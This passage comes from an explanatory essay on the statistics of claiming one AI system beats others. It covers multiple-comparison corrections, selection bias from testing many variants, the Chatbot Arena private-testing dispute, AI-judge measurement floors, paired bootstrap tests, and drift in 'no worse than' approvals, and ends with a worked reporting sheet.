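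To claim a win over every baseline, the developer tests the design against each one at the usual significance level and makes the claim only if every test succeeds. This is an intersection–union test, and it needs no correction for the number of baselines. *Familial inference* (2022) credits the proof to Berger in 1982. If the claim is false, at least one baseline is as good as the new design, so making the claim requires a lucky win over that particular baseline, whatever the other results.

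The drawback is low power. If four independent tests have 80% power each, all four succeed only 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time, so the tests will usually fail to show that a design is better than all four baselines even when it is. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the same calculation for a drug that must improve two outcomes (64%) and recommends a larger trial. With four baselines, 95% power for each test guarantees at least 80% overall, but requires about two-thirds more test enquiries than 80% power does.

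*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) mentions an easier remedy, which is to relax the significance level for each test. The FDA rejects this for drugs because it weakens the evidence on each outcome. The same objection applies to baselines, because an agency that already owns the older model with the careful prompt will read "beats every baseline" as a claim about that model.

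In practice, power is often higher than 41%, because the tests all use the new design's score and so tend to succeed or fail together. If each pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, all four succeed about 56% of the time. Weak baselines also reduce power very little, because the design will nearly always beat them. The result usually depends on the closest rival, so a developer gains most by leaving that one out.

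A claim that the new design beats at least one baseline needs a correction for multiple comparisons, because each extra baseline is another chance to win by luck. If four baselines are all as good as the new design and the tests are independent, each with a 2.5% chance of a false win, the chance of at least one false win is 1 − 0.975⁴, or about 10%. With ten baselines, it is about 22%.

The Holm procedure is a standard correction for testing against several baselines. It uses the p-value from each comparison, which is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four baselines, the smallest must be at most 0.05/4, the next at most 0.05/3, and so on. The developer stops at the first p-value above its limit. The table shows two invented sets of results.

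| Step | Holm's limit | First set of p-values | Second set of p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.0167 | 0.004 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.200 | 0.045 |
| Wins under Holm | | two baselines | none |
| Win over every baseline | | no | yes |

The second set looks paradoxical, because a design that beats all four baselines must beat at least one. But a developer who commits to the stronger claim can't claim anything if even one test fails. The developer therefore has to choose the claim before seeing the results. Someone who chooses afterwards has two chances of success, and so a higher risk of error than either test allows.

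Dunnett's test compares several groups with one shared group. It accounts for the correlation between the comparisons, so it is slightly less strict than treating them as unrelated. With four baselines and large groups of equal size, the new design must lead a baseline by about 2.44 standard errors of the difference, compared with 2.50 if each test uses a quarter of the 5% significance level. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves a result. The usual tables for the test assume separate groups, as in a drug trial. When every AI system answers the same questions, the correlations are different and the developer has to estimate them from the data.

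### Multiple comparisons with the best

An agency with no favourite wants to know which systems could still be the best. The statistician Jason Hsu developed a method for this called multiple comparisons with the best. It compares each system with the highest-scoring of the others, using a margin w that allows for chance and for the number of systems. A system that leads by more than w is the best, one that trails by more than w is not, and any other is undecided.

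Suppose the agency uses 1,000 enquiries to test the four AI systems remaining from the search for rivals, and w is 2.5 points for every comparison.

| System | Resolved | Lead over the best of the others | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| New design, improved prompt | 78% | +2 | Could be the best |
| Another company's model | 76% | −2 | Could be the best |
| Older model, careful prompt | 75% | −3 | Not the best |
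| Older model, default prompt | 61% | −17 | Not the best |

The agency can drop the two versions of the older model and choose between the other two on price. With 2,000 enquiries, w would fall to about 1.8 points, and the same scores would show that the new design is the best of the four.

### The best of several variants

These tests assume that the developer entered one design. Developers often build several variants, test them all and report the one with the highest score, which is partly luck. If N variants are equally good and chance moves their scores independently, the best score is on average this far above its true value:

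| Variants tested | Excess, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 11 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 |

On 1,000 enquiries, the standard error of a 78% score is about 1.3 points. The best of ten equally good variants would therefore score about 80% by chance, a gain as large as the new design's lead over the other company's model.

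Variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing the best is real. Suppose the variants' true ratings typically differ from their average by 10 points and chance moves each measured rating by another 10. The measured ratings then typically differ from their average by about 14 points, and the best of ten appears about 22 points above it. Only half of that lead is real. As with rivals, the developer should test the chosen variant again and report the new result.

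### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, using records of about two million votes. In the run-up to the release of Llama 4, they found 27 private variants from Meta on the site, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. According to the conference abstract, the provider with 27 variants made one model public, and it ranked second. Developers could see their private results and did not have to publish them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters models on the site.

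To measure the effect of luck, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% interval of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11. With errors of that size, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more over a quarter of the time. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, but some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

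The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its figures are inconsistent. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from 20.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which operates the site, disputed the size of the effect. It argued that the simulation's result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants would differ. It estimated that the gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. The estimate is plausible for equally good variants, since it matches the table above if the standard error is about 5 points. LMArena also said that helping developers find their best model is good. That is true, but it doesn't justify publishing the score used to select the model.

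The two sides also disagree about whether the policy was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) published rules that allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously, get the results privately and withdraw a model. But LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests its rules had not made this clear.

LMArena also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes after its release. Arena's later rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 30, 2026, apply the label, now "preliminary", to any model tested anonymously before release, but don't give a number of votes. The version in use by October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule. Both versions still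 let developers test several variants privately and keep the results private. Singh and colleagues had asked for a public limit on variants, such as three at a time, and for every score to be published.

New votes remove the effect of luck only if the old votes no longer count. If Arena combines 2,000 votes from the selection stage with 2,000 new ones, about half of the excess due to luck remains. The rules don't specify whether Arena discards the earlier votes.

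More votes also don't help if the model on the leaderboard differs from the one released. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta's Llama 4 entry was customised to appeal to voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena's current rules require developers who launch a model there before its release to confirm in writing that it is identical to the version they plan to release.

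### Gains smaller than the measurement error

Even an honest test of one variant may not be precise enough for the gain it reports. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured how small a difference AI judges can detect when they score one answer at a time. Nine judges gave about 350,000 scores on a scale from 0 to 5, mostly for the same 42 systems. Anand then separated the sources of variation. With one run per judge, the smallest detectable difference, or measurement floor, is

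floor = 1.96 × √(2E), where E = V_q / n_q + V_j / n_j + V_r / (n_q × n_j)

Here n_q is the number of questions and n_j the number of judges. V_q measures how much the systems' relative scores change from question to question, V_j how much they change from judge to judge, and V_r the remaining variation.

Adding more questions can't reduce the second term. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, the floor with one judge is 0.63 points for 30 questions and 0.54 for all 80. Anand's variances imply that the floor with one judge would still be about 0.47 with unlimited questions, and that adding a second judge would lower it to about 0.48 with only 30 questions.

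Across the four question sets Anand tested, the floors ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points at the usual number of questions. Anand also converted 60 improvements from published papers to the same scale. Their median was 0.28 points, below every floor. Only MT-Bench appeared often enough for a direct comparison, and all 17 improvements claimed on it were below its floor.

An improvement below the floor can still be real, but one run with one judge isn't enough to distinguish it from chance. These floors may be too high for many of the papers, because the panel included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, and Anand's general scoring instructions were less precise than MT-Bench's own. A paper that compares a model with a slightly modified copy may also need less data than one that compares unrelated systems, because the model and its copy will probably do well and badly on the same questions.

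Whether disagreement between judges counts as error depends on the claim. A developer needs a second judge to claim that the new design's answers are better, but not to claim only that one named judge gives them higher scores.

Judges agreed far more when Anand asked which of two answers was better, but an answer shown first won 8.6 percentage points more often than the same system's answer shown second. The median gain in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7 points. With one judge, 37 of the 53 gains (70%) were below the floor, which was about 10 points for tests of 500 to 805 questions.

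### The paired bootstrap

A developer can compare systems more precisely, without adding questions, by giving every system the same questions and analysing the differences between their results on each one. The paired bootstrap is one method for doing this.

1. For each enquiry, record +1 if only the new design resolved it, −1 if only the rival did, and 0 otherwise.
2. From the 2,000 recorded differences, draw 2,000 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, and average them.
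3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages is the 95% confidence interval.

Suppose only the new design resolves 8.5% of enquiries, only the other company's model resolves another 6.5%, and the two have the same result on the rest. The new design leads by 2 points, with an interval of about 0.3 to 3.7. If each system had answered a separate batch of 2,000 enquiries, the interval would have been about −0.6 to 4.6, which includes zero. Testing both systems on the same enquiries narrows the interval because a batch that happens to be easy raises both scores.

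The interval accounts only for chance variation in which enquiries arrived. Anand found that, with AI judges, resampling only the questions gives an interval 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow, because it ignores differences between judges. A claim about a training method also has to account for chance variation between training runs.

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a paired test for training methods. The developer trains the baseline and the new version with the same random seeds, records the difference for each seed, and applies both a bootstrap and a sign-flip test. The sign-flip test calculates how often an average difference this large would appear if each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Du tested six small modifications meant to improve image or text classifiers, using three seeds. An ordinary unpaired test found two significant gains, but the paired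 procedure found none.

The test is this conservative because three differences have only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs, and two of them, all positive and all negative, are always at least as extreme as the real result. The p-value therefore can't fall below 2/8 = 0.25, so the test would miss even a very large improvement. Getting a p-value below 0.05 takes at least six seeds, which lower the minimum to 2/64, or about 0.03.

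With three seeds, the bootstrap alone has the opposite fault. If all three differences have the same sign, every average drawn from them has that sign too, so the interval excludes zero. This happens about a quarter of the time even when the two methods are equally good. A developer who can do only three runs should report the three differences and not call the gain significant.

### Drift through "no worse than" claims

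A developer who wants to replace a system with a cheaper or faster one can use a non-inferiority test, as drug researchers do. The developer sets a margin, such as 2 points, and must rule out a larger loss. If the developer compares each version only with the one before it, the losses can add up, as they can in a series of drug trials. Five updates could each lose 2 points and pass the test, yet together take the enquiry line from 78% to 68%.

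A developer who tests one candidate per generation is unlikely to lose the full 10 points, because a version that is really 2 points worse passes only about 2.5% of the time. Versions that are worse by less than 2 points pass more often, and if the developer tries many candidates, a bad one will eventually pass.

Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated this problem, which drug researchers call "bio-creep", in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019). The simulated software detected a disease, and its two performance measures were the share of sick patients it identified and the share of healthy patients it cleared. An update passed if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

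In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Every two updates therefore lowered both measures by 1.25 points. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest version, the software ended up significantly worse on both.

Comparing every update with the original version limits the total loss, but later improvements can be lost. If the enquiry line improves from resolving 78% to 85%, a later update that resolves 77% could still pass. Feng and colleagues instead require each update to pass against every version approved so far, which is another intersection–union test. This controlled the drift in their simulations, but it can delay good updates. In a simulation where updates alternately improved and worsened, comparing only with the latest version gave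 the best average performance.

### A reporting sheet

Most of the facts a reader needs to judge a claim fit on one page. The sheet below covers the enquiry line after the search for rivals and a final test on 2,000 new enquiries. The scores repeat those above, and the new details are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Planned claim | The new design resolves more enquiries than every other system on the list |
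| Comparison set | Older model with the default prompt; older model with the careful prompt; another company's model |
| When the set was fixed | September 30, 2026, before anyone scored the final test |
| Who chose it | The agency's technical staff, who earned a bonus for any rival that won |
| Limits on rivals | No staff involved; at most 1.5 times the new design's cost per enquiry |
| Left out, and why | Careful prompt with the hardest tenth of enquiries going to staff: uses staff (79% in an earlier test). Staff answering everyone: too expensive (80%). Keyword search: too weak to affect the claim (52%) |
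| Tuning budgets | 30 prompts each for the new design, the careful prompt and the other company's model, plus about 200 for the new design during development. None for the default prompt, which the agency uses as supplied |
| Variants of the new design | Ten; the developer chose one using separate enquiries |
| Search for rivals | Three rounds of up to 40 hours; staff used 112 of the 120 hours; the last round found no rival that won |
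| Test | Every system answered the same 2,000 enquiries; each comparison had to succeed at the 5% level |
| Lead over the other company's model | 2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.7) |
| Lead over the careful prompt | 3 points (1.3 to 4.7) |
| Lead over the default prompt | 17 points (14.8 to 19.2) |
| Reference for later versions | This version and every later one that the agency approves |

The row on what was left out matters most to a buyer, because it includes two options that scored higher than the new design.

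The evidence supports this statement: "On 2,000 enquiries, the new design resolved more than each of three other AI systems available by September 30, 2026. It beat the closest by 2 points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.7). We excluded systems that use staff, one of which had scored higher in an earlier test." An advertisement could shorten this to "resolved more enquiries than three other AI systems" and link to the sheet. It could not call the design "the best system for benefit enquiries", because the agency's own staff had already found a better one.
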